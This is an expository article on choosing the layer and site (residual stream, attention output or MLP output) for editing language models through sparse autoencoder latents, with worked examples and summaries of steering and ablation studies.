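# Where to edit a language model with sparse autoencoder latents: the choice of site and layer

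## Latents, sites and edits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers train SAEs on language models because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while an SAE's units, called latents, more often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a landmark or a bug in code.

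Researchers can also change a latent while the model runs. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Other researchers switch latents off to learn whether an answer depended on them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed small groups of latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B while it judged statements true or false. Removing one kind of group reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 1% for random groups.

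Anyone who makes such a change has to choose among dozens of layers in the model and several places within each.

### The layer and its three sites

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and passes through the layers in order. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the stream. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back. The equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for layer ℓ come to this:

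a_ℓ = Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

m_ℓ = MLP_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ)

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. Applying the last line repeatedly shows that the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding plus all block outputs so far. The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales vectors at various points in a real model.

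The three sites are the attention output (a_ℓ), the MLP output (m_ℓ) and the residual stream (h_ℓ). In practice, these labels don't always refer to exactly these vectors. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for all three sites in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Its MLP dictionaries use the block's output after normalisation, which is what the stream receives. Its attention dictionaries use the joined outputs of the attention heads before a final linear map and a normalisation step, so a direction from one of them has to pass through both before it reaches the stream. The MLP block also has a wider hidden layer, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists separately from the MLP output. An SAE trained on that hidden layer has directions in a different space.

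### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Take an activation h from any one site. The SAE encodes it into a code z and then decodes z into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The code has far more entries than h, but nearly all of them are zero. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction d_i, so the second equation also reads ĥ = b_dec + Σ z_i d_i. Each active latent contributes its own direction, scaled by its value. (Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues reserve that word for the concepts that the model itself may represent.)

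The function σ decides which latents are active. Write u for the vector W_enc h + b_enc, the pre-activations. The four common choices treat u differently, as a made-up case with four latents shows:

| Function | Value of latent i | Result for u = (3, 2, 0.4, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, u_i) | (3, 2, 0.4, 0) |
| TopK | u_i if it is among the k largest entries of u, otherwise 0 | (3, 2, 0, 0) with k = 2 |
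| BatchTopK | in training, u_i if it is among the Bk largest entries in a batch of B activations; in use, u_i if it exceeds one shared threshold θ; otherwise 0 | (3, 2, 0.4, 0) with θ = 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | u_i if it exceeds the latent's own threshold θ_i, otherwise 0 | (3, 0, 0.4, 0) with thresholds 1, 2.5, 0.2, 0.2 |

TopK keeps a latent on only if it is among the k strongest for that activation. JumpReLU compares each latent only with its own threshold, so a weak latent can stay on while a stronger one is turned off. BatchTopK lets some activations use more than k latents and others fewer. It switches to a fixed threshold after training because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the code for one input would otherwise depend on the other inputs in the batch.

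ReLU SAEs need a penalty on the size of the code to keep it sparse. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty shrinks every positive value towards zero. As a result, z_i may be smaller than the amount of direction d_i present, and an edit that subtracts z_i d_i may leave some of that direction behind.

Reconstruction is never perfect, and the error term e = h − ĥ can be large. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, meaning that they replaced an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. The model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

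### Ablation, clamping and addition

An edit changes one or a few latents and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. Ablation sets z_i to zero. Clamping sets it to a chosen value c. Addition raises it by a chosen amount s, whatever its original value.

The usual way to carry out a clamp goes back to Templeton and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the steps. Encode h to get z. Compute the error e = h − ĥ and put it aside. Replace z_i with c, decode the changed code, and add e back. Since only one term of the decoder's sum has changed, the new activation is

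h' = ĥ + (c − z_i) d_i + e

and because ĥ + e is just h,

h' = h + (c − z_i) d_i.

Encoding and decoding together amount to adding one vector to h. Its direction is fixed, but its length depends on the input, because z_i does. Ablation sets c = 0, which gives h' = h − z_i d_i, the form that Tiwari and colleagues use. Addition gives h' = h + s d_i, where the added vector does not depend on the input. Editing several latents at once adds the sum of their vectors.

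Suppose the activation has two dimensions and h = (4, 2). Two latents are active: latent 1 at 3, with direction d_1 = (0.6, 0.8), and latent 2 at 2, with direction d_2 = (1, 0). The decoder bias is zero. The reconstruction is 3d_1 + 2d_2 = (3.8, 2.4), and the error is (0.2, −0.4).

| Edit to latent 1 | New value | Vector added | Result, error kept | Result, error discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
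| None | 3 | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (3.8, 2.4) |
| Ablate | 0 | −3d_1 = (−1.8, −2.4) | (2.2, −0.4) | (2, 0) |
| Clamp to 10 | 10 | 7d_1 = (4.2, 5.6) | (8.2, 7.6) | (8, 8) |
| Raise by 10 | 13 | 10d_1 = (6, 8) | (10, 10) | (9.8, 10.4) |

At a token where latent 1 is off, ablating it does nothing, while clamping it to 10 and raising it by 10 both add (6, 8). Over a whole text, clamping holds the latent at one value, while addition keeps its variation from token to token and raises every value by 10. This matters in practice because Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token position, including the many where the latent would normally be off.

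Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, shift a chosen set of latents by fixed amounts to make models refuse harmful requests. Because the decoder is affine (a linear map plus a constant), they can compute the resulting vector once, in advance, and run the model without the SAE. A clamp or an ablation, however, requires running the encoder at every token because the edit depends on z_i.

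Several other procedures fit the same formula:

- Mean-ablation, which *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares with ablation to zero, is a clamp to the latent's average value.
- *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on vision models, multiplies a latent by a factor γ. This adds (γ − 1) z_i d_i, which is nothing at all where the latent is off.
- *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) takes the values of a group of latents from one sentence and puts them into another, so the clamp targets come from a real input.

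Edit strengths are hard to compare between papers. Templeton and colleagues measure a clamp in multiples of the latent's highest observed value and mostly try values from −10 to 10. A negative clamp adds the latent's direction in reverse, although the encoder itself never produces a negative value. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to raw values between 100 and 575. Raw values are also hard to interpret without the length of d_i, which Lieberum and colleagues fix at 1 but some SAEs do not.

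The vector form also narrows down what the choice of site can change. Since h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ, adding a vector to the MLP output has exactly the same effect on the stream as adding it to the stream after the layer. Adding it to the attention output differs only in that the change also enters the input of the same layer's MLP block. Most of the difference between sites must therefore come from their dictionaries, which contain different directions and give latents different values on the same text.

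### Keeping or discarding the error

The last column of the table shows the result of splicing in the edited reconstruction without restoring the error. Every entry, including the one with no edit, is off by the same (0.2, −0.4). The model receives two changes, the intended one and −e, and its output reflects both.

In real models, the SAE's reconstruction error can be larger than the intended edit. Tiwari and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.21 for their SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and a cosine similarity of 0.89 between activation and reconstruction. Together, these figures imply that the error is a little under half the length of the activation. Ablating their most effective group of latents removed only 5.7% of the activation's norm on average. They subtracted the latents directly, which left the error in the activation. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction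 would have discarded the error, a change several times the size of the intended edit.

Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing raised the model's loss most at the residual stream, although the SAEs at all three sites left a similar share of variance unexplained. They conjecture that this is because a single block's output is only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is only a small error in the input to later layers.

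Adding the error back ensures that inserting an SAE does not by itself change the model's output, as *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains. Researchers can therefore insert many SAEs at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) places one, with its error term, after each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, which gives 425,984 latents to study. However, the error may contain part of the concept under study. If the SAE captures only some of what the model represents about the Golden Gate Bridge, ablating the bridge latent leaves the rest in the error term e, where later layers can still use it.

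### Direct and indirect effects

Let v be the vector that an edit adds to the stream after layer ℓ. Since later blocks only ever add to the stream, v is still there at the last layer, L. But those blocks also read the altered stream, and some of them will now write something different. The total change at the end is

h'_L − h_L = v + Σ (Δa_k + Δm_k), summed over the layers k after ℓ.

The direct effect of the edit is the change in the output caused by v alone, and the indirect effect is the change caused by the sum of the differences in what later blocks write. The model turns the final stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, by normalising it and multiplying by a matrix. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* that if the normalisation factor stays at its original value, the logits are linear in what each layer writes, so the two effects add up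 to the total. In practice the edit also shifts that factor slightly, so they add up only approximately.

*Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure the total, direct and indirect effects of an attention head, and the method also works for latents. To measure the total effect, we make the edit at its layer and let the model run. For the direct effect, we run the model unedited and add v only at the end. For the indirect effect, we make the edit at its layer and subtract v at the end, which leaves only the changes that the edit caused in the outputs of later blocks.

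A latent's direct and total effects can differ enough to change how important it appears. If ablating a latent directly lowers the correct answer's logit by 2, and later blocks respond by raising it by 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.5 and the latent looks unimportant. Such compensation does occur and is called self-repair. An ordinary ablation experiment measures only the total effect, so it cannot distinguish a latent that had little effect from one whose loss was offset by later layers.

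The direct path stays at one token position, because only attention moves information between positions. If a researcher edits the word "bridge" in a prompt, any change to the answer ten tokens later is an indirect effect. The balance of direct and indirect effects also depends on depth. McGrath and colleagues removed the outputs of whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that early removals had large total effects but almost no direct ones. The effects of very late removals were almost entirely direct, since few blocks remained to process the change.

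A researcher planning an edit therefore has to choose the site, the number of layers to edit, and where to read the result. The site determines which dictionary is available and, if the edit discards the SAE's reconstruction error, how much damage that does. After a single edit, every later block can respond to the change. Repeating the edit at later layers may counteract that response, or it may push the model too far. The model's output gives the total effect but doesn't separate the direct and indirect parts. Re-encoding the stream at a later layer shows which latents have changed along the way, but it requires another SAE, which has its own error term and a TopK or JumpReLU rule that can hide or exaggerate a small change.

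## The case for one edit in the residual stream at a middle layer

Researchers who edit latents usually make one change, in the residual stream, at a layer near the middle of the model. The practice goes back to Templeton and colleagues, whose work made latent editing widely known. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so their Golden Gate Bridge clamp acted only at that layer. Four months later the interpretability company Goodfire opened a public demo with the same design, using one SAE at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3-8B (*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Users could set a latent anywhere between its highest observed value and the negative of that value.

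### Why the stream, and why the middle

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so one edit there can remove a concept that several blocks added, and the editor doesn't need to know which ones. If blocks at layers 4, 9 and 12 add 1, 2 and 1 units of the same direction, the stream contains 4 units after layer 12, and a latent for that direction in a layer-12 residual SAE has a value of about 4. Ablating that latent removes the whole amount. Layer 9's MLP output contains only 2 units, so ablating the latent in an SAE on that output leaves the contributions from layers 4 and 12 in place.

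Editing at a middle layer is a compromise between editing too early and too late. In the first few layers, the model may not yet have combined "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" into one landmark, so there may be no latent for the landmark to edit. In the last few layers, the latent may exist, but few blocks remain that could use it to choose a topic or retrieve related facts. At a middle layer, the concept is available to edit and about half the model remains to respond to the change, although that response can also counteract the edit.

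This compromise does not work for every latent. Goodfire's researchers found that some latents were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. They conjecture that the model spreads some concepts over many layers, including layers after the SAE. In the example above, if layer 20 adds another 3 units of the direction, an edit at layer 12 misses them. A later edit would catch more of the concept but leave fewer layers to act on the change. If they are right, the best depth should vary from concept to concept, and there is no reason to expect it to be exactly halfway through the model.

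### What latents do at different depths

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on depth. They sampled 100 residual-stream latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all, and gave each latent two scores. Both scores start from the logit lens, which treats the latent's decoder direction as if it were the final residual stream and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the latent's list.

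The input score measures whether the latent responds to the tokens on its list. Arad and colleagues collect the tokens that activate the latent most strongly across many sentences and compute the fraction that appear on the list.

The output score measures whether editing the latent makes the model produce those tokens. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the strongest latent activation on the prompt. They then take the token from the list that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

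P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(edited) − P(unedited)

A score near 1 means that the edit made a token from the list almost certain to come next.

Two latents from Gemma 2 2B show the contrast. One at layer 8 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, at layer 22, has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

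In the first half of both models, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. In between, both scores are low.

The low output scores of middle-layer latents do not undermine the case for editing there, because the score counts only tokens that the logit lens predicts, which are the ones the direction favours through its direct effect. A middle-layer latent that changes the topic by altering what later blocks write could promote quite different tokens and so score low. The low scores therefore show that middle-layer latents rarely act directly on the next word, which is already a premise of the case for editing there.

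The output score is still useful for choosing latents. Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from a latent's list appeared in steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for latents from all layers, and about 0.8 for latents from the later layers alone. Keeping only latents with output scores above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, with or without the early layers. Selecting latents by output score therefore raised the count more than restricting them to later layers, although the count relies on the logit lens too.

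A fairer comparison of depths comes from AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model rates steered answers from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, reading fluently and following the instruction. On Gemma 2 9B, unfiltered latents averaged 0.29 at layer 20, just under halfway up, and 0.39 at layer 31, about three-quarters of the way. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.1, the order reversed, with 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31. Few middle-layer latents score that high, so the layer-20 figure probably rests on a small group. Even so, a random latent did better at the later layer and a carefully chosen one did better in the middle. (Simply prompting the model scored 1.07 at both.)

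The edit that Arad and colleagues define discards the error term. The resulting damage may differ between layers, which makes all these comparisons harder to interpret.

### Steering near the output

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how hard they had to push a latent to get a fixed result. They added multiples of its decoder direction to the residual stream and looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. The positive coefficients ran from 0.25 to 20. They tested only latents that were more often active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and discarded those that barely changed the model's output. Some of the remaining latents never reached the threshold:

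| Model | Layer | Depth | Latents that missed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 92% | no usable figure, because the text broke down |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 |

In both Gemma models, steering became less reliable close to the output. In Llama, every latent worked at both depths, but the deeper one is only 72% of the way through the model. The table includes no layers from the first 45% of any model, so it is evidence against very late edits but doesn't show that a middle layer is better than an early one.

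A latent can miss the threshold without being too weak. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which found only 57.5% of the refusals an independent judge identified. At a coefficient of 20, the search and the judge agreed on only half of the answers, because text that has collapsed into repetition contains no stock phrases. A latent could therefore miss the threshold because the text fell apart before refusals became common. The latents that missed at layer 36 still affected refusals, which dropped substantially when Khan and colleagues subtracted those latents' directions with a coefficient of 20.

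Within a layer, latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and the coefficient needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and −0.33 at layer 36. Khan and colleagues suggest that adding one direction also adds a little of every similar direction, so nearby latents related to refusal strengthen the effect. A layer may therefore look easy to steer because of how its SAE happened to divide up the concept.

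### Strength relative to the activation

Khan and colleagues attribute the breakdown at layer 24 to scale. They report that the norm (length) of the residual stream is about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, and infer that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the edit they define, h' = h + αd_i. That formula adds a vector of the same length at both layers, so the vector is smaller relative to the stream at layer 24. If their code also multiplies the vector by the stream's norm, the vector is 2.5 times as long at layer 24 but the same fraction of the stream at both layers. In either case, the norm alone doesn't explain why the text broke down.

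The useful quantity for comparing layers is the relative strength of an edit,

r = ‖v‖ / ‖h‖,

where v is the added vector and h is the activation before the edit. Each block normalises the stream before reading it, which largely cancels the stream's length and leaves its direction. An edit matters to the next block mainly through how far it turns the stream. If v is perpendicular to h, it turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is r. Take a vector of length 75. At layer 22, where r is 1, it turns the stream by 45 degrees. At layer 24, where r is 0.4, it turns it by only 22 degrees. A researcher who used the same vector length at both layers might conclude that the later one resists steering, when the edit there was simply smaller.

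Measuring edits in multiples of the latent's highest observed value, as is usual, does not solve this problem. Suppose that this value, times the length of the decoder direction, is 5% of the activation norm for one latent and 20% for another. Setting both to ten times their maximum adds a vector about half as long as the activation for the first latent and about twice as long for the second. Arad and colleagues scale by the strongest latent on the prompt, which makes edits within a layer more similar in size but still does not keep r constant across layers.

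There are two sound ways to compare layers. Applying the same set of relative strengths at every layer shows where the model responds most to an edit of a given relative strength. Tuning the strength separately at each layer and comparing the best results shows where steering can work best. The best layer may differ between the two comparisons, since a layer that needs a strong edit could still produce the best text.

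### A sweep with tuned strengths

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to make reasoning models adopt a particular strategy, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. They tuned the strength for each latent by starting high and lowering it until the text stopped repeating itself, which removes most of the problem of scale. A language model then judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text.

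They compared layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Suitable latents were rare at layers 0, 3, 7 and 11 and common from layer 23 on. When they averaged the three best latents at each layer, control was poor in the shallow layers but strong and fairly stable beyond layer 20, about 56% of the way up. They recommend middle-to-late layers.

Part of this pattern comes from how they chose candidates. A latent qualified only if the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest for it included at least two keywords for the strategy, such as "alternatively". That test favours latents with a direct effect on the output, which Arad and colleagues found mostly in late layers. A shallow latent that caused backtracking by affecting later computation would probably have failed the test.

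Results from the late end of the sweep are stronger evidence against the middle. Fang and colleagues ran their main experiments at the last layer, where by their notation the edit comes after the final block, so within that token's pass it can only change the scores of possible next tokens. The edit still induced the intended strategy in 76% of cases on competition mathematics problems, averaged over two models, compared with 41% for directly raising the scores of the strategy's keywords.

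The explanation may be that the model's output becomes part of its input. Once the edit has made the model write the opening words of a new approach, every layer processes those words at the next step, and the model continues from them. For behaviour that a few words can start, the generated text can replace the later-layer processing that the argument for a middle-layer edit relies on. An edit meant to change an answer within a single token cannot work this way.

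### Where a direction is learned and where it is added

All three of these depth comparisons change two things at once. Moving from layer 10 to layer 20 changes both the depth at which the vector is added and the SAE it comes from. If the results improve, the reason could be the new depth or a better latent.

The layer that supplies a direction and the layer where it is added can be chosen separately, because the residual stream has the same dimensions at every layer. A researcher can take a decoder direction from a layer-20 SAE and add it at layer 12 or 28. Its direct effect is nearly the same at any layer, but its indirect effect changes because a different set of blocks processes it. Adding the same vector at different layers would therefore show how much the later computation contributes.

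Only addition is easy to apply at a layer other than the one where the SAE was trained. Clamping or ablating a latent requires its current value, which has not been computed yet if the edit comes before that layer.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, treat the layer a steering direction comes from and the layer where it is added as separate settings. For ordinary steering vectors, they tried four roughly evenly spaced depths for both collecting activations and adding the vector. For SAE latents, the SAE fixed the source layer, and they added the decoder direction at several candidate layers. They report the best score over all combinations of layer and strength, so it is unclear which pair of layers works best.

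How well an edit works depends heavily on finding the right latent. Ye and colleagues looked for latents that were consistently active across a set of example texts. On Gemma 2 9B, latents chosen from the last token of a prompt that asked for a behaviour, before any answer, had a success rate of 70%. Latents chosen from activations averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour had a success rate of 21%. Each method was tested at its best layers and strength, so a poor choice of injection layer cannot easily explain the gap. Two researchers who edit the same layer can therefore get very different results if they look for latents at different points in the text.

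### Choosing a layer in advance

Testing every layer takes a lot of compute, especially if you first have to train an SAE for each one. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing the layer beforehand when the goal is to control which language a model writes in.

The rule starts with one vector per language at each layer, namely the average activation on text in that language minus the average on text in the others. The next step is to correlate every pair of vectors and find the eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, … of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one direction. The largest one's share of the total,

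f = λ_max / Σ λ_j,

measures how far the languages have a common structure, and s = 1 − f measures how distinct they are. The rule picks layers where the two curves cross, at f = s = 0.5. With four languages and eigenvalues of 2, 1, 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, f is 2/4 and the layer qualifies.

The reasoning is similar to the general case for editing at a middle layer. An edit cannot single out one language at layers where structure shared across languages dominates, and the model often switches language but produces poor text when the edit is made where the differences dominate. Researchers can also do the calculation on ordinary residual activations, before training any SAE.

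In Gemma 2 9B the curves cross near layers 14 and 23, a third and just over half of the way up the model. In Llama 3.1 8B they cross between layers 13 and 15, a little before halfway. In the experiments, each model received a translation task with the prompt in one language and was steered towards another, for all pairings of 20 languages. Steering at the predicted layers gave the best overall balance between writing in the intended language and translating well. The curves use no steering results, so this was an independent test of the rule.

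The rule does not hold for every goal or every SAE. When the prompt was already in the intended language, steering in Llama improved steadily with depth, while in Gemma it worked better at earlier layers. The public Llama Scope SAEs showed no crossing and gave negligible results at every layer, even though the model's activations had a clear crossing at layer 15. The new multilingual SAEs outperformed the public Gemma Scope SAEs at the predicted depths, but the Gemma Scope SAEs occasionally did better at some other layers. The model's structure may determine where a language edit could work, but the SAE must also have latents that distinguish the languages there.

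Nobody has shown that the same calculation would find the right layer for refusal or for a landmark. For those, a researcher can compare candidate latents from several layers by their output scores. This takes less compute than a full sweep because each latent needs one edited pass, but it will tend to miss latents that affect the output indirectly.

### Which layers researchers have tried

The reputation of the middle layers also owes something to which layers researchers tested:

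| Work | Model | Layers edited | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Llama-3-8B | 19 | the demo had one SAE |
| Assogba and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | the middle layer and one on each side | earlier reports favoured middle layers |
| Assogba and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 | the only SAE available |
| Arad and colleagues, on AxBench | Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | the benchmark supplies latents for these two |
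| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | 17 and 32 | they expected 32 to steer well and picked 17 arbitrarily |

Assogba and colleagues relied on earlier reports about steering with ordinary activation vectors, not SAE latents. In each model they tested three neighbouring layers, and they chose layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 17 of 32 in Llama. If they centred each sweep on half the number of layers (13, 21 and 16), each chosen layer was at the edge of its sweep, and a layer further out might have done better. Their defence against harmful requests worked at these layers, but such narrow sweeps were unlikely to reveal a better layer elsewhere.

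Jørgensen and Hansen tested layers 17 and 32, which are much further apart, at 40% and 76% of the model's depth. They developed their method for choosing latents entirely on layer 32, then applied it to layer 17 as a check. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas the original AxBench study used one setting for all. SAE steering generally scored better than in the original study, and it came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, in several of the subject areas they tested.

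For Gemma 2 9B alone, these studies report useful edits at layers 14, 17, 20, 23, 31 and 32, which range from about a third to three-quarters of the way through the model. The studies used different tasks, latents and units of strength, so their results do not show which of these layers work better. The results do suggest that a researcher whose only SAE is in that range should look for a better latent and tune the strength of the edit before concluding that the layer is wrong.

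## The case for editing what an attention or MLP block writes

A latent in a residual-stream SAE shows how much of a direction has built up by a given layer, but not which blocks wrote it. An SAE trained on one block's output shows only what that block adds, so editing its latents, unlike editing the residual stream, can test where the model computes a concept.

### How much each edit removes

Suppose a residual latent has a value of 6 after some layer, and the dictionary for that layer's MLP output contains the same direction. The 6 could have come about in several ways:

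| Carried from earlier layers | Written by this MLP | In the stream | Left after ablating the residual latent | Left after ablating the MLP latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Ablating the residual latent has the same result in every row, so it gives no information about the source. Ablating the MLP latent has a different result in each. When the MLP writes −2, it is partly erasing the concept, and ablating its contribution raises the amount in the stream to 8. (SAE values are never negative, so the MLP dictionary would need a latent for the opposite direction, with a value of 2.)

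If earlier layers supply 4 units of a concept and the MLP supplies 2, removing the MLP's contribution still leaves later blocks with two-thirds of the original amount. If those blocks respond to anything above 3, the output may not change. A weak effect from editing a block's output therefore does not show that the model ignores the concept, since the block may have written only a small share of it. Conversely, a strong effect from ablating the residual latent shows that later layers use the concept, but not that this layer computed it.

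### Tracing a residual latent to its sources

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, looked for the sources of residual latents in Gemma 2 2B. Their method uses only decoder weights. They take a latent's direction f after layer L and compare it with every direction in three other dictionaries, for the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. For each dictionary P they compute

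s(P) = max_k f · d_k(P).

All the directions have length 1, so s(P) is the highest cosine similarity of any latent in P. The latent with that similarity is called the predecessor in that dictionary.

If a latent has a close match only in the previous residual stream, the match suggests that the layer passed the latent on. A close match only in an attention or MLP block suggests that the block created it, and close matches in both suggest that the block modified something already in the stream. One layer-7 latent, in a chain about particle physics, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 with its best match in the previous stream.

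Similar directions don't prove that one latent causes another, so Laptev and colleagues tested whether removing a predecessor changed its target. They used five random tokens from each of 35 web texts, at layers 6, 12 and 18. At each token and layer, they sampled up to 25 active latents as targets, about 13,000 in all. If a target had an active predecessor, they subtracted the predecessor's value times its direction, at that token only. They recorded how often the target switched off and by what fraction its value fell.

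Residual predecessors had the most influence. Removing a predecessor lowered the target more when no other predecessor was active. When the stream and a block both had active predecessors, the target usually stayed on until the researchers removed all of them, as one would expect if each supplies part of the target's activation. Removing a random one of the five closest matches switched off the target much less often than removing the closest.

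Laptev and colleagues suggest that residual predecessors matter most because the stream is the main channel between layers. The size and timing of the edits probably contribute too. A single block usually writes only a small part of what the stream contains, so an edit to its output has less to remove. Removing a latent from the previous stream also changes what the layer's own blocks read, so they may write less of the concept. In the mixed cases, removing the residual predecessor was about as likely to switch off the block's predecessor as to switch off the target itself. An edit to the MLP output comes after both blocks have run and can only remove what the MLP wrote.

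For an MLP predecessor, the effect on the target is easy to write down. Let u_i be the target's pre-activation and w_i its row of the encoder matrix. Removing a predecessor with value a and direction d_p changes the pre-activation to

u_i' = u_i − a (w_i · d_p),

and the target switches off if u_i' no longer exceeds its threshold. The matching method compares decoder directions, but this change depends on the target's encoder row. Lieberum and colleagues, whose residual and MLP dictionaries the experiment used, start the encoder and decoder with the same directions and then let them diverge during training. A close decoder match can therefore have less influence on the target than its cosine suggests.

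The method also misses some causes. After a removal, the target was often as likely to stay active with no active predecessor as to switch off. In a few cases, removing an MLP latent made a new predecessor appear in the same layer's attention output. The model had already computed that output, so the edit cannot have changed it, and some of the recorded changes must be noise.

The experiment is least informative about attention, because Laptev and colleagues trained their own attention dictionaries and suspect that they did not train them well enough. Few residual latents in Gemma had an attention predecessor, but such predecessors were common in Llama 3.1 8B with the public Llama Scope SAEs.

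Their survey of active latents suggests where a block edit is most likely to find something new. In Gemma, the share of latents with an active predecessor only in the previous stream rose over the last ten layers, and the share with one only in the MLP fell after layer 18. Late layers seem to inherit most of their latents. (Laptev and colleagues also used their matches to steer at several layers at once.)

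### What attention latents can show

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) used edits at an attention block to answer an open question about how GPT-2 Small does the indirect-object task. In this task, the model reads "After John and Mary went to the store ..." and can correctly predict "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain attention heads detect the repeated "John" and pass on a signal about its position, which helps later heads predict "Mary", but nobody knew what that signal represented.

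Kissane and colleagues ablated the latents of the layer-5 attention SAE one at a time, keeping the error term, and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" after each ablation. This difference dropped notably for three latents. All three appeared to respond to repeated names according to whether the earlier mention came before or after "and".

They then tested this explanation without the SAE. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from altered prompts. When the prompts had new names and extra filler text but kept the name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. An ablation in the residual stream might have found latents with the same meaning but would not have shown that the layer-5 attention block supplied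 them.

Latents are also more precise targets than whole heads. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. Ablating one of these heads would disrupt all of its tasks.

Later in the same circuit, several heads copy the name to the output. Editing only one of them may not change the prediction, so an edit has to cover the group. With SAEs trained on text for this task, swapping just two latents at each site changes the predicted name almost as reliably as swapping directions calculated from the known names. This success depends on knowing the circuit in advance, which is rare for other behaviours.

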